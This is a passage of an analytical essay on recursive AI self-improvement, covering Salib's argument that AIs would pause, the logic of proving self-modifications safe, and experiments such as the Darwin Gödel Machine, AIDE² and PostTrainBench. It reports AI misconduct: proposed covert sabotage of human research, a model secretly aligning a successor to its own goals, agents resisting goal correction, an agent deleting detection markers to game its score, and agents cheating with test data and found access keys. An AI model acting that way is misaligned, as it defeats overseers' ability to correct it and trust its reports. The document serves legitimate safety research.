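Salib expects most learned goals to refer to the AI that has them, so even an exact copy with the same weights could compete with the original. For example, if an AI wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, its copy becomes a competitor. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members wanted, as companies and governments sometimes do. Salib considers faster hardware a fairly low-risk improvement, though a very large increase in speed might change what the AI cares about. He adds that getting faster hardware could take many steps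 in the physical world, perhaps including building a new chip factory, which would give people more chances to notice.

Salib, replying to readers as petersalib, narrowed his claim to improvements that could plausibly change an AI's goals in unplanned ways. He accepted that some other improvements are less risky, but thought they were less likely to transform what an AI can do. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it makes the plateau harder to predict. A company can buy the chips and run the copies itself, so its AI does not need to build a factory in secret. Ord doubts that an agent could get far by redesigning only its scaffold, which gives Salib some support. But thousands of copies working as tireless researchers would be a large change in themselves, and they could spend their time working out how to align a successor.

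A cautious AI could also build helpers that are too limited to threaten it. An AI called Sable does this in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how Sable makes versions of itself that are smarter in narrow fields, including biomedicine, but "lobotomized so as to follow orders". Sable is fictional, but its approach is close to what Gans allowed, and it shows how an AI might become dangerous to people before it could trust a full successor.

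An AI could also improve itself in small steps and undo any that go wrong. Salib answers that a successor whose goals had changed would not want to go back, because it would want to protect its new goals. This is a good answer if the AI replaces itself, but it is less convincing if the original keeps running and controls whether the changed copy runs.

Small steps might also make alignment easier. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that AIs competitive with people would not have to align a vastly superior mind straight away. They could start with a slightly more capable successor that they still trusted, using much the same methods people had used on them. If this works, the plateau might be a series of short delays. But the approach might also fail gradually, as small differences between successors add up until the latest has quite different goals from the first.

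### Orders, rivals and simple goals

An AI's reluctance matters only if the AI decides whether improvement goes ahead. At present its developers decide, and the AI agents that write their code or run their experiments don't have to want the new model to exist. Salib acknowledges that people could push AI past the human level themselves. He also says that using AIs unaware of their situation to improve other AIs is a serious danger, but he does not count this as self-improvement. That is a reasonable limit for a paper about motives, but it excludes the form of recursive self-improvement already under way.

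A reluctant AI could refuse to help, but its makers could then retrain it or use a different model. Salib suggests that AIs might go further and hold back human research by corrupting data, adding bugs, damaging hardware or producing false results that lead researchers to dead ends. Besides fear of their successors, they would have another motive, because companies tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

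He presents this as a way AIs could save people from themselves. The idea is not very reassuring, because an AI that could secretly sabotage its makers' research would already have escaped their control, and it could use the same skills for purposes people would like much less.

Even if every AI would prefer a general pause on self-improvement, each might improve itself for fear that another would do so first. Salib thinks AIs could handle this problem better than people do. They might share their code so that others could verify their plans, and exact copies could predict one another. At first there would also be very few AIs able to improve themselves, perhaps only one. He admits that sharing code helps only if the other AI can understand it, which may require a breakthrough in interpretability. The number of such AIs might also grow as companies kept building capable systems, and a single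 AI that was reckless, or wrong about its successor's goals, could end the pause.

One reply to *truepath's shortform*, which raises much the same argument as Salib, points out that an AI may improve itself despite the risk if it would otherwise never achieve its goals. Suppose an AI expects its developer to retire it soon, leaving a 1% chance that any later system will pursue its goals. Building a successor with a 20% chance of sharing those goals would be a good bet. Salib treats the threat of replacement as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it could equally be a reason to build a successor quickly.

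Simple goals might also make an AI less cautious. Another reply in the same discussion suggests that an AI with a simple goal could align its successors more easily and improve faster, while an AI with complicated human values had to wait. Caution would then hold back the AIs that people would most like to win. Salib's example of bending and casting partly answers this objection, because the AIs learned different goals from the simple objective of making paperclips, so a simple objective does not guarantee a simple learned goal. But an AI that did have a simple, explicit goal might still find it easier to check whether a successor shared it.

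Finally, an AI might improve itself a lot before it recognised the risk. Salib replies that almost everyone can understand the risk, so an AI should recognise it by the time it reaches roughly human ability, and would then pause. But an automated search can improve an AI without understanding goals, much as evolution improved brains. If the AI's goals changed during this process, the version that paused would protect the new goals rather than the original ones.

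### What successor alignment leaves unsolved for people

If all these replies fail and AIs do wait until they can align their successors, people would gain time. But they would not be safe when the wait ended, because the AIs would pass on their own goals. Salib warns that if people push AI beyond human level, the resulting systems will probably solve alignment first and then build stronger systems that do not serve human interests.

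*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an AI that can rewrite itself will correct what it sees as flaws, which may not be the ones people want corrected. If its makers accidentally gave it a goal they dislike, the AI may see any loss of that goal as the flaw.

AI may also be better placed to solve its version of the problem. It could run experiments on copies of itself, work much faster than people, and check a proposed successor against its own reactions as often as needed. People, by contrast, disagree about what they want and often cannot say what it is. The two problems share some difficulties, though. A method that let an AI read goals in its own weights could let people read them too, so a misaligned AI that discovered such a method might keep it secret.

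People might not notice if an AI aligned its successor with its own values. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question, based on the scenario in *AI 2027*, in which a model can choose to do this while making the successor appear to evaluators to follow the official specification. An AI that did this would have solved successor alignment, and the better its solution, the harder it would be for people to correct the successor's goals later.

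The same gap limits a popular proposal to have AI do the alignment research. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, welcomes help from AI but thinks fully automating this research is close to a contradiction. Once people hand over the research completely, the last alignment work they do is on the AI that takes over. If that AI is not aligned with humanity, it could do excellent research on aligning its successors and still give the next system goals that no person chose.

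## What logic says about proving a self-modification safe

A person or AI building a new AI system would want to know before it runs that it will keep the intended goals and limits. A mathematical proof could establish this where testing cannot, because a proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including those nobody thought to test. An ideal safety tool would prove that a changed system is safe and that any changes the system later makes to itself will be safe too. It would have to work even when the new system is more capable than its checker. Someone would also have to define "safe" precisely.

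### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how statements of arithmetic can refer to themselves. The machine starts with one program that acts in the world, which can be any ordinary learning program, and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms, statements it takes to be true, which describe its hardware, its starting code, the resources each computation uses and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. The axioms also define a *utility function*, a formula that scores outcomes.

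The proof searcher generates possible new programs and tries to prove a particular theorem about each of them. In simplified form, the theorem is

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep searching)

where *u* is the utility the machine can expect over the rest of its life. When it finds a proof, it runs the new program, which may rewrite anything, including the proof searcher.

This test is demanding because the machine might find an even better program if it kept searching, so a proof that switching now is better must also prove that waiting isn't worthwhile. The proof has to account for everything the new code will do, including any later rewrites it makes to itself. For example, the machine could remove the requirement for proofs, but only after proving that it would do better without it.

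A proof guarantees a good change only if the axioms and the utility function are right. If the axioms misdescribe the hardware or the surroundings, a valid proof can lead to a harmful change. Schmidhuber's theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, because anything follows from a contradiction. And if the utility function counts paperclips, the machine will use correct proofs to make itself better and better at making paperclips.

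Such proofs are also hard to find. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so the machine must pass up some real improvements. A machine with limited time and memory must pass up many more. Schmidhuber's search method divides its time among possible proof-writing programs and gives longer programs much smaller shares. As problems get harder, its running time grows no faster than that of the best such program, but it may be slower by an enormous constant factor. Suppose the best program is ten instructions long, in a language with 50 instructions. It gets about one part in 10^17 of the search time, so if it would take one second on its own, it would take roughly three billion years as part of the search.

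Schmidhuber replies that some proofs are easy. The machine might prove that doubling the speed of one of its subroutines is worth the effort without calculating the utility of either choice. A faster proof searcher would then make later proofs easier to find. He adds that if an improvement has no proof, people can't do much about it either. But people often accept improvements without proof because they have seen them work. Yampolskiy considers searching for such proofs infeasible in practice, and cites researchers who think programs can only improve themselves by experiment. The later Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of proofs.

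### Löb's theorem

A machine that has difficulty finding proofs could build a successor that is better at finding them, but it would then have to rely on the successor's proofs. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits how far a formal system can prove that even its own proofs are reliable.

Let T be a formal system, that is, a set of axioms and rules for reasoning, which includes ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem concerns statements of the form "if P has a proof in T, then P is true". This sounds like something T should be able to prove about any statement P. In fact, T can prove it only when it can already prove P itself. In symbols, with T ⊢ P for "T proves P" and □P for the statement "P has a proof in T":

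If T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if L has a proof in T, then P", or □L → P.

1. Suppose L has a proof in T. Then T can also prove that L has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Together, L and □L give P. So if L has a proof, P has one too, and T can prove this fact: □L → □P.
2. We assumed that T proves □P → P. Joining this to the first step gives □L → P.
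3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
4. Since L has a proof, T can prove □L as well. L and □L again give P.

If P is a false statement such as "1 = 2", then □P → P amounts to the claim that T will never prove that 1 = 2. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove this claim about itself can also prove that 1 = 2. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's result.

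### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. A *tiling* agent will approve a successor much like itself, with similar goals. That successor can approve another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

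Suppose an agent builds bridges, and builds one only if it can prove in T that the bridge will stand. It wants to hand the work to a faster successor that follows the same rule in the same system T. The agent cannot list the bridges its successor will build, because it would have to do all the design work itself. It therefore needs a general argument, such as this one:

1. The successor will build a bridge only if it has a proof in T that the bridge will stand.
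2. So every bridge it builds will have such a proof.
3. So every bridge it builds will stand.

The agent can prove the second statement by inspecting the successor's code. To derive the third from it, the agent needs to know that if T proves that a bridge will stand, then it will. This has the form □P → P, and by Löb's theorem, T can prove it only for bridges that T can already prove will stand. The agent would have to check every bridge separately, which defeats the purpose of having a successor.

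The example already includes a safeguard people often suggest, which is that the first agent require its successor to act only on proof. This guarantees only that there will be proofs that the bridges will stand. A human engineer would conclude from those proofs that the bridges will stand, because the engineer believes that T is reliable. But if T included that assumption about itself for every statement, it could prove every statement, including the false ones.

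The simplest remedy is to give the first agent a stronger system than its successor. The first agent might use T plus the axiom that T is reliable, and it could then approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor could only approve one with a still weaker system. If the first agent starts with ten such axioms, they run out after ten handovers. The later agents, which are supposed to be the most capable, would use the weakest systems.

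Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found a way for every generation to use the same axioms. Roughly, each agent reasons about an unspecified number that falls by one at each handover. Because the number has no fixed starting value, it never has to reach zero. But when trust can continue forever, agents may also put off a task forever. An agent that has to press a button once, at any time, may leave the job to its successor because it knows the successor will see that it gets done. The successor and every agent after it can reason the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

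Another approach is for agents to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can be 99% confident in its successor's conclusions without contradicting itself. This does not show that the confidence is justified, and Armstrong did not prove that such agents would tile. Demski and colleagues sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

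### Trusting a system too capable to predict

The bridge builder's difficulty begins because it cannot foresee what its successor will do. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, turn this into a general principle, named after Vernor Vinge. If an agent could predict in detail what a smarter successor would do, it would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor abstractly. They point out that the usual mathematical model of a rational agent, which chooses whatever action has the highest expected utility, does not reflect this principle.

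People already reason this way about some machines. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played better than its programmers, so they could not have predicted its moves. But they knew how it searched through possible sequences of moves. As the Alignment Forum's page on *Vingean reflection* explains, this gave them good reason to believe that its moves were aimed at winning.

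The programmers could be confident because they had written the search and the scoring rules themselves. A modern model's developers know how they trained it, but they cannot directly see what goals it has. Theorems about abstract trust won't supply that knowledge, so someone would first have to find out the successor's goals, perhaps through interpretability.

MIRI also tried implementing part of the theory. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built one of the partial remedies in an existing proof assistant, software that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. They ran into difficulties that were not apparent from the earlier theory, mostly because of how the proof assistant handles general statements about different types of object.

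Fallenstein and Soares concede that real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs. They defend proof-based agents as the best formal model available at the time, and one that might lead to insights about more realistic agents. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but given their concession, Löb's theorem does not show that an actual AI will be unable to build a successor, and today's models help build their successors without proving anything about them.

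### When a rational agent would change its goals

An agent that can predict its successor's behaviour may still approve a bad change if it judges the result by the wrong standard. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent that can rewrite their own goals. Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. A bug lets it enter a command that replaces its goal with a formula that always gives the maximum score.

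Suppose the agent wins 60% of its games, a win is worth 1, and an agent with the new formula would stop trying and lose every game. The table shows the average value each kind of agent would expect per game.

| Kind of agent | Keeping its goal | Replacing its goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Replaces the goal |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Might do either |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0 | Keeps the goal |

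The hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have then, so the new formula looks perfect to it. The ignorant agent uses its current goal but doesn't realise that the change will affect its play, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent uses its current goal and foresees that the change would make it stop trying to win.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent would not rewrite its goal if it only made changes that were strictly better by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues later dropped that condition. They proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing the best actions, every change it makes to itself will leave its later actions just as good by its original goal, even though their model lets it make any change at any time.

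The proof does not cover every way of cheating. A realistic chess agent would not rewrite its goal, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. The proof also assumes that the agent always finds the best action, which no real system does.

The realistic agent also resists correction. If its designers find they gave it the wrong goal, it will try to stop them from changing that goal, because the change would make things worse as judged by the goal it has now. If they meant it to learn its goal gradually from people, it has reason to switch off the learning and keep its current goal. Salib's prediction that AIs will hold back from improving themselves depends on this kind of agent. Such an agent would preserve its goals when modifying itself, but its overseers could not easily fix a mistake in them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that preserving a bad goal would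 offer little reassurance.

### Does self-modification need a theory of its own?

Alignment researchers have argued for years, largely in online discussions, about whether an AI needs any of this theory to change itself safely. Some think that sound reasoning about self-modification may be complicated, and that an AI could become able to change itself before it realises that it needs a theory. For example, an AI might make a change that it expects to affect only how it acts, assuming that if the result is bad, its later self will be disappointed and undo the change. But if the change also affects what disappoints the AI, its later self will see no reason to undo it.

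Small risks also add up over many changes. For a billion changes to carry a total risk of about 1%, each can have only about a one in a hundred billion chance of going wrong. Some researchers in this camp think only verified proofs could be that reliable.

Their critics reply that this treats a highly capable AI as more foolish than a person. Someone with a well-understood tool for modifying people, who could test each change first, might be able to make a better person with high confidence. An AI that understood its own design should see that a change might damage its ability to correct mistakes, and try the change on an isolated copy. If it repaired one of two faults that had been cancelling each other out, the copy would immediately behave worse, and the AI could reverse the repair or look for the other fault.

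Testing on copies works well when a fault shows up quickly, but less well for changes in goals. A copy with different goals may behave normally until it has an opportunity the test did not offer, and if it recognises the test, it may behave well on purpose. A careful AI might therefore make far fewer changes, and the need for safety would then slow it down after all.

#### Agents that do not improve themselves

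People could also try to avoid the problem by building AI that does not modify itself. Yudkowsky and others have discussed "known-algorithm non-self-improving" agents, built from methods people understand and run on very large computers. If the methods were transparent enough, people could monitor the AI's reasoning and would not have to ask whether its goals would survive a long series of rewrites. But the AI would lack any ability that self-improvement could have added, so a less careful project might overtake its builders.

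A rule against self-modification could also be hard to enforce. People cannot rewire their brains to do arithmetic better, so they invented calculators. An AI that could not edit itself might build outside tools to do some of its thinking. Its developers would still need to make it accept their limits.

Critics of this idea see no meaningful difference between an AI that modifies itself and an AI that does AI research. They argue that if people can align this year's systems, letting those systems help design next year's creates no separate problem. They add that if an AI builds a successor against its developers' wishes, the developers have already lost control of that AI.

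This is right if "aligned" means that the AI can and will make its successor safe. But an AI that means well might still be much better at making its successor capable than at aligning it, partly because a program can measure many capabilities while people have to judge whether goals are good. Lenat's EURISKO was an early example, since it left the problems of control to Lenat. If AI speeds up capability research more than alignment research, each generation could leave its developers with a harder problem and less time to solve it. Self-modification would then make alignment harder even though it posed no new kind of problem.

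Today's models are hard to classify as self-modifying or not. People understand the training algorithm and decide when to run it, so training looks like a known method that doesn't involve self-improvement. But training changes billions of weights without anyone checking the individual changes, and nobody can fully interpret the result. Some researchers would call training self-modification only if the AI chose when to train and on what data. That distinction is becoming less useful because agents now write much of the training code and some of the data.

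### Proofs for 123 software libraries

AI has recently made formal proofs much easier to obtain. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Schmidhuber's search would have had to try vast numbers of proof-writing programs, whereas a trained model can make good guesses about what to try next.

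In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported similar progress for ordinary software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude first had to fix some of the code, and it found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Experts had once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4.

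The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude's proofs cover 239 of these test programs and every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude proved that each program will exit normally on any such input, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its built-in checks. Testing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

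These proofs, described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), are too long for anyone to read in full, but nobody needs to. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued that proof-writing suits AI because it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense. A proof checker, which is small enough for people to verify, rejects any invalid proof. A simple program can therefore check the work of a much more capable AI, as long as people have stated the right theorem.

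Even for these libraries, the theorem doesn't guarantee correct answers, because a program that never crashes can still give wrong ones. The proofs also rely on a mathematical model of RISC-V computer chips and the Linux operating system. Like a Gödel machine's axioms, this model could be wrong about the real system.

Stating the right theorem is much harder for an AI's goals. "This program does not crash" has a precise meaning in terms of memory and instructions, but nobody has an equally precise statement of "this model will pursue the goals its developers want". A model's calculations are easy to describe exactly as arithmetic on a known list of weights, but that description contains no term for honesty, harm or the wishes of a developer. A formal definition based on inputs and outputs would also need an accurate account of how the outputs affect the world. Better proof-writing does not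 solve this, because a proof checker cannot check whether people chose the right definition.

Proofs could be more useful for the software around a model. Developers might prove that an agent's scaffold never gives it access to certain files, or that the program that records its actions cannot skip an entry. Such a proof would still hold if the next version of the model had different goals, as long as the hardware worked as described and the model could not change the software. But the agent could still use the actions the software permits, such as writing code for its successor, in ways its overseers did not intend.

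## Experiments with systems that modify themselves

Researchers who build self-modifying systems cannot prove that a change is safe, so they test each change instead, usually only to see whether the system performs better. This has been enough to produce real improvements, some of which carry over to new tasks, but it has been much less reliable at catching changes in how a system behaves.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

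Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. Their system is a coding agent, a scaffold of Python code around a commercial model that never changes. The agent writes and repairs software, so it can also modify its own scaffold. The researchers assume that an agent that scores higher on programming tests will also be better at editing its own code.

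One round has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but gives all of them some chance.
2. A second model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a longer test.
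5. The program adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. It discards the rest.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20% for the first agent. The best open-source agent designed by people scored 51% on the same tasks. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were practical. For example, the first agent could only overwrite whole files, and a descendant added a tool for replacing one exact piece of text.

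Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts missing. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a small subset of the tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no changes | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

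When the first agent made every edit, the editor never improved, so there was no recursion. The system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, but its gains tapered off quickly. Recursion added another 11 points. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the recursive version would have kept improving after 80 rounds.

The archive mattered even more than recursion. About half the child agents in the full system lost the ability to edit code, and others worked but scored worse than their parents. The archive let the system go back to an earlier agent. Without that option, a bad edit made the next improvement harder to find, and the score barely rose.

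The gains carried over to other models unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the run, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the starting agent scored 19%. But the best Polyglot agent, whose scaffold had developed around OpenAI's o3-mini, scored only about one percentage point higher than the starting agent with either of two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements are general, which seems generous. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reviews later experiments and finds that evolved scaffolds can keep their gains on new tasks and models, depending on how the model and scaffold interact.

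### An agent that deleted the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its model's weights, its rules for choosing parents or its tests, so an agent could not raise its score by rewriting the tests. In a separate experiment, one agent found another way to get a score it had not earned.

The agent's model sometimes made up a tool call and its result, including a report that all the tests had passed, when it had run nothing. The researchers gave the system the task of reducing these fabrications. The agent's code added markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool, and a hidden program searched the model's own text for the same markers. Finding them there would mean the model had faked a tool call.

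One agent scored 1.67 out of a possible 2 with genuine improvements, such as better records of tool use. Another scored 2 after only two modifications by deleting the markers that the detector needed to find fabricated tool calls. Its instructions had told it to leave the markers alone, and it had not solved the fabrication problem.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more common when the agents could see the code. Anyone could spot the trick by reading the edit, but not by looking at the score.

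### Improving the improver

Ren and colleagues list several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine. One, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses which agents to develop partly by how well their descendants perform. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger change. In the original system, people wrote the procedure that proposed improvements, and it suited only programming. A *hyperagent* is a single program with one part that does the task and another that edits both parts, so it can also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements.

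On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the original system had. Their accuracy at predicting which research papers a conference would accept rose from zero to 71% in 100 rounds, though the zero is misleading because the first agent failed to answer in the required format. In a third task, the agents wrote reward formulas for training a simulated four-legged robot. They practised on making it walk, then had to make it raise its body as high as possible. Their formulas almost always taught it to jump, while those from an earlier system often taught it only to stand tall.

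The original system mostly failed at the paper and robot tasks until people rewrote its procedure for each one. It then did nearly as well as the hyperagents, and the difference was not statistically significant. The hyperagents therefore replaced some human engineering but did not clearly surpass it.

The best evidence that the hyperagents became better at improving comes from a transfer test. The researchers took hyperagents that had developed on paper reviewing and robotics tasks, froze the part that does the editing, and gave them 50 rounds to build a program that marks olympiad mathematics. The resulting program agreed with expert markers 63% of the time. The original editing part made no progress in the same number of rounds. Moving only the evolved editing part to a fresh agent produced almost the whole gain, so the benefit came from better editing rather than skills learned on the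 earlier tasks. The evolved editors tracked past scores and wrote notes for later rounds. One note recorded that a change had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers, and the next note set out a correction.

But this advantage shrank when Zhang and colleagues let both kinds of hyperagent keep editing themselves for 200 rounds. Those with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. That looks more like a head start than compounding growth. The researchers consider compounding possible but say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

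### AIDE² and the ignition test

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that applies self-improvement to AI research. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve programs, such as one that trains a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. Each new version gets the same budget and replaces the current best only if it scores higher on data that the research agent never sees.

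In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Its grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by the company's own research agent, which engineers had developed over two years. After two early successes, improvements came every 8 to 22 attempts, the last on the 85th, so they continued late into the run but did not become more frequent. In two more runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites.

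The gains also transferred to other tasks, with the final agent matching or beating the company's agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. One of these, improving a weather-forecasting model, was unlike any task in the run. However, an earlier version, from the 47th attempt, did better than the final one on two of the four, so the last rewrites may have suited the selection tasks more than research in general.

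For progress to speed up, an improved agent must also be better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues call their test of this the *ignition test*. They put the agent from the 47th attempt in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the company's own agent, in three runs of 50 attempts each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent seemed to reach a similar grade in about half as many attempts, but the researchers consider the result inconclusive because they could not afford enough runs.

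*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) states as a general rule that an agent limited to a fixed set of possible changes will eventually stop improving, so lasting acceleration requires the set itself to expand. Hyperagents enlarge the set by making the improvement procedure editable, but the model inside them still limits what they can do. Systems that change their weights may still keep the same learning method. In *Harness-S* (2026), for example, an agent learns from its own experience while its training algorithm and checker stay the same.

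### Agents that train other models

The scaffold experiments leave out the training of new models, which is the main way AI companies improve their products. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do part of this work. Each agent received a small pretrained model, one high-end chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test. The agent had to find its own data and write its own training code.

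The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that their developers had post-trained. Models without post-training reached 18.1% when they were shown a few worked examples before each question. Much of the agents' gain may therefore have come from teaching the models how to answer. The agents did better on narrow targets. One trained a Google model to 89% on a test of using software tools, while Google's own version scored 67%, though Google had trained its version for many purposes rather than just this one.

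Scores have risen since. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists an official score of 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and reports its own measurement of 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a less powerful chip.

Gao and colleagues also trained a smaller, open-weight model to do this work. They built 281 practice tasks from research papers and existing tests, recorded stronger models attempting them, and trained the smaller model on the best records. Its score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above the 27.8% they measured for GPT-5.5. The training also helped on tests outside the practice tasks, but the model stayed weak at the hardest mathematics. The stronger models had rarely made progress on such problems, so there were few good records to learn from. Gao and colleagues note that this was not a full loop of self-improvement, because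 they never had the trained model train its own successor.

Rank and colleagues caught agents cheating by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, and using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. An AI judge checks for rule-breaking, and any agent it catches gets the untrained model's score. *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that several of the benchmark's rules are so specific that they may have been added after agents cheated in early trials. Agents also took shortcuts that the rules allow. In ten runs, DeepSeek's agent had a larger model produce answers for the small one to copy, which Gao and colleagues consider a relatively simple way to raise a score.

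### What happens to safety behaviour

A self-modifying agent can become less safe without anyone attacking it or intending the change. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists four causes: retraining, accumulated memories, faulty tools, and changes to the agent's workflow. For example, training a model on its own output can make it refuse fewer harmful requests.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports experiments on memory. In one, a coding agent drew strategies from its past work and consulted them in later tasks. The researchers gave it requests for harmful code before and after it built up these strategies, and measured how often it refused and how often the requests succeeded. They found that it behaved less safely as its experience accumulated. In another experiment, several models sometimes acted unsafely when given records of past successes and failures, but never did so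 without them.

This probably happens because an agent picks up simple rules that went along with success. For example, a customer-service agent whose records show that refunds lead to high ratings may start giving refunds to people who are not entitled to them. The researchers wrote some of the test memories by hand, so the experiment is better evidence that such memories can cause unsafe behaviour than of how often agents would form them.

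The decline can be sudden. In one of the experiments, safety remained stable until it collapsed at round 60. An inspector who tested that agent at round 50 and found nothing wrong would have had no reason to expect the collapse.

Agents' behaviour can also drift while their weights stay the same. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes groups of agents whose behaviour changes as they read and add to a shared memory, and calls this a kind of implicit self-modification. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes a closed group in which one agent made a dangerous proposal. Not all the other agents supported it at first, but later participants neither corrected nor reported it, and some added details, calling this "academic exploration". The paper argues that such decline is inevitable when a group receives no outside feedback, but its logs show only that it can happen.

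AIDE² shows that self-improvement does not always make behaviour worse. Srikanth and colleagues asked its agents to speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the speed-up survived when the code ran as part of a real training program. The first agent gamed the visible measure in 55% of 38 cases, and the final agent still did so in 32%, compared with 39% for the company's own agent. Nobody had selected for the drop between the first and final agents, which amounts to only about nine cases. The hidden grade may have helped, because agents that merely exploited the scores they could see would have done worse on it.

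### Attempts to limit drift

Several groups built tests and defences in 2026. *SEABench* (2026) compares an agent's behaviour before and after a series of updates. It uses ordinary pressure and feedback from users instead of an attacker, so that any new misbehaviour comes from the agent's own adaptation. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, lists defences that monitor memory, including MAGE, which keeps a separate "shadow" memory as a source of safety warnings. The Moral Anchor System uses statistical monitoring to detect and respond to shifts in an agent's values.

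Other researchers demand stronger evidence before a system adopts a change. Srikanth and colleagues cite one method that makes every modification pass a statistical test, and another that improves the evaluators alongside the agents they score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a self-modifying system could keep one part it cannot change, which would evaluate the rest and stop it if necessary. The agent that deleted its markers shows why the records must also be out of the system's reach, since even an unchangeable evaluator is little use if the system controls the information it receives.

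All these defences need a signal that accompanies bad behaviour, so they are most promising for behaviour that a test can elicit, such as agreeing to write harmful code, and less promising for a change in goals.

### How reliable the checks are

Even checks on performance can go wrong. The seven accepted rewrites in AIDE² raised its grade by an average of only about 0.011 each, and the grade varies from run to run. If a worse agent scores better by luck, the system adopts it and builds on it. More runs would reduce the noise, but grading candidates already costs far more than proposing them.

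The modified code is also hard to understand. Srikanth and colleagues cannot tell which parts of their final agent make it better and which are leftovers. One rule, meant to stop the agent from choosing a lucky result, never changed any choice. Another rewrite patched a faulty scoring script so that one failed case no longer crashed the whole evaluation. The patch appears to have been harmless, and the researchers present it as a welcome repair. But it shows that the agent's code could affect how the researchers scored its work, and a harmful patch might have done so too.

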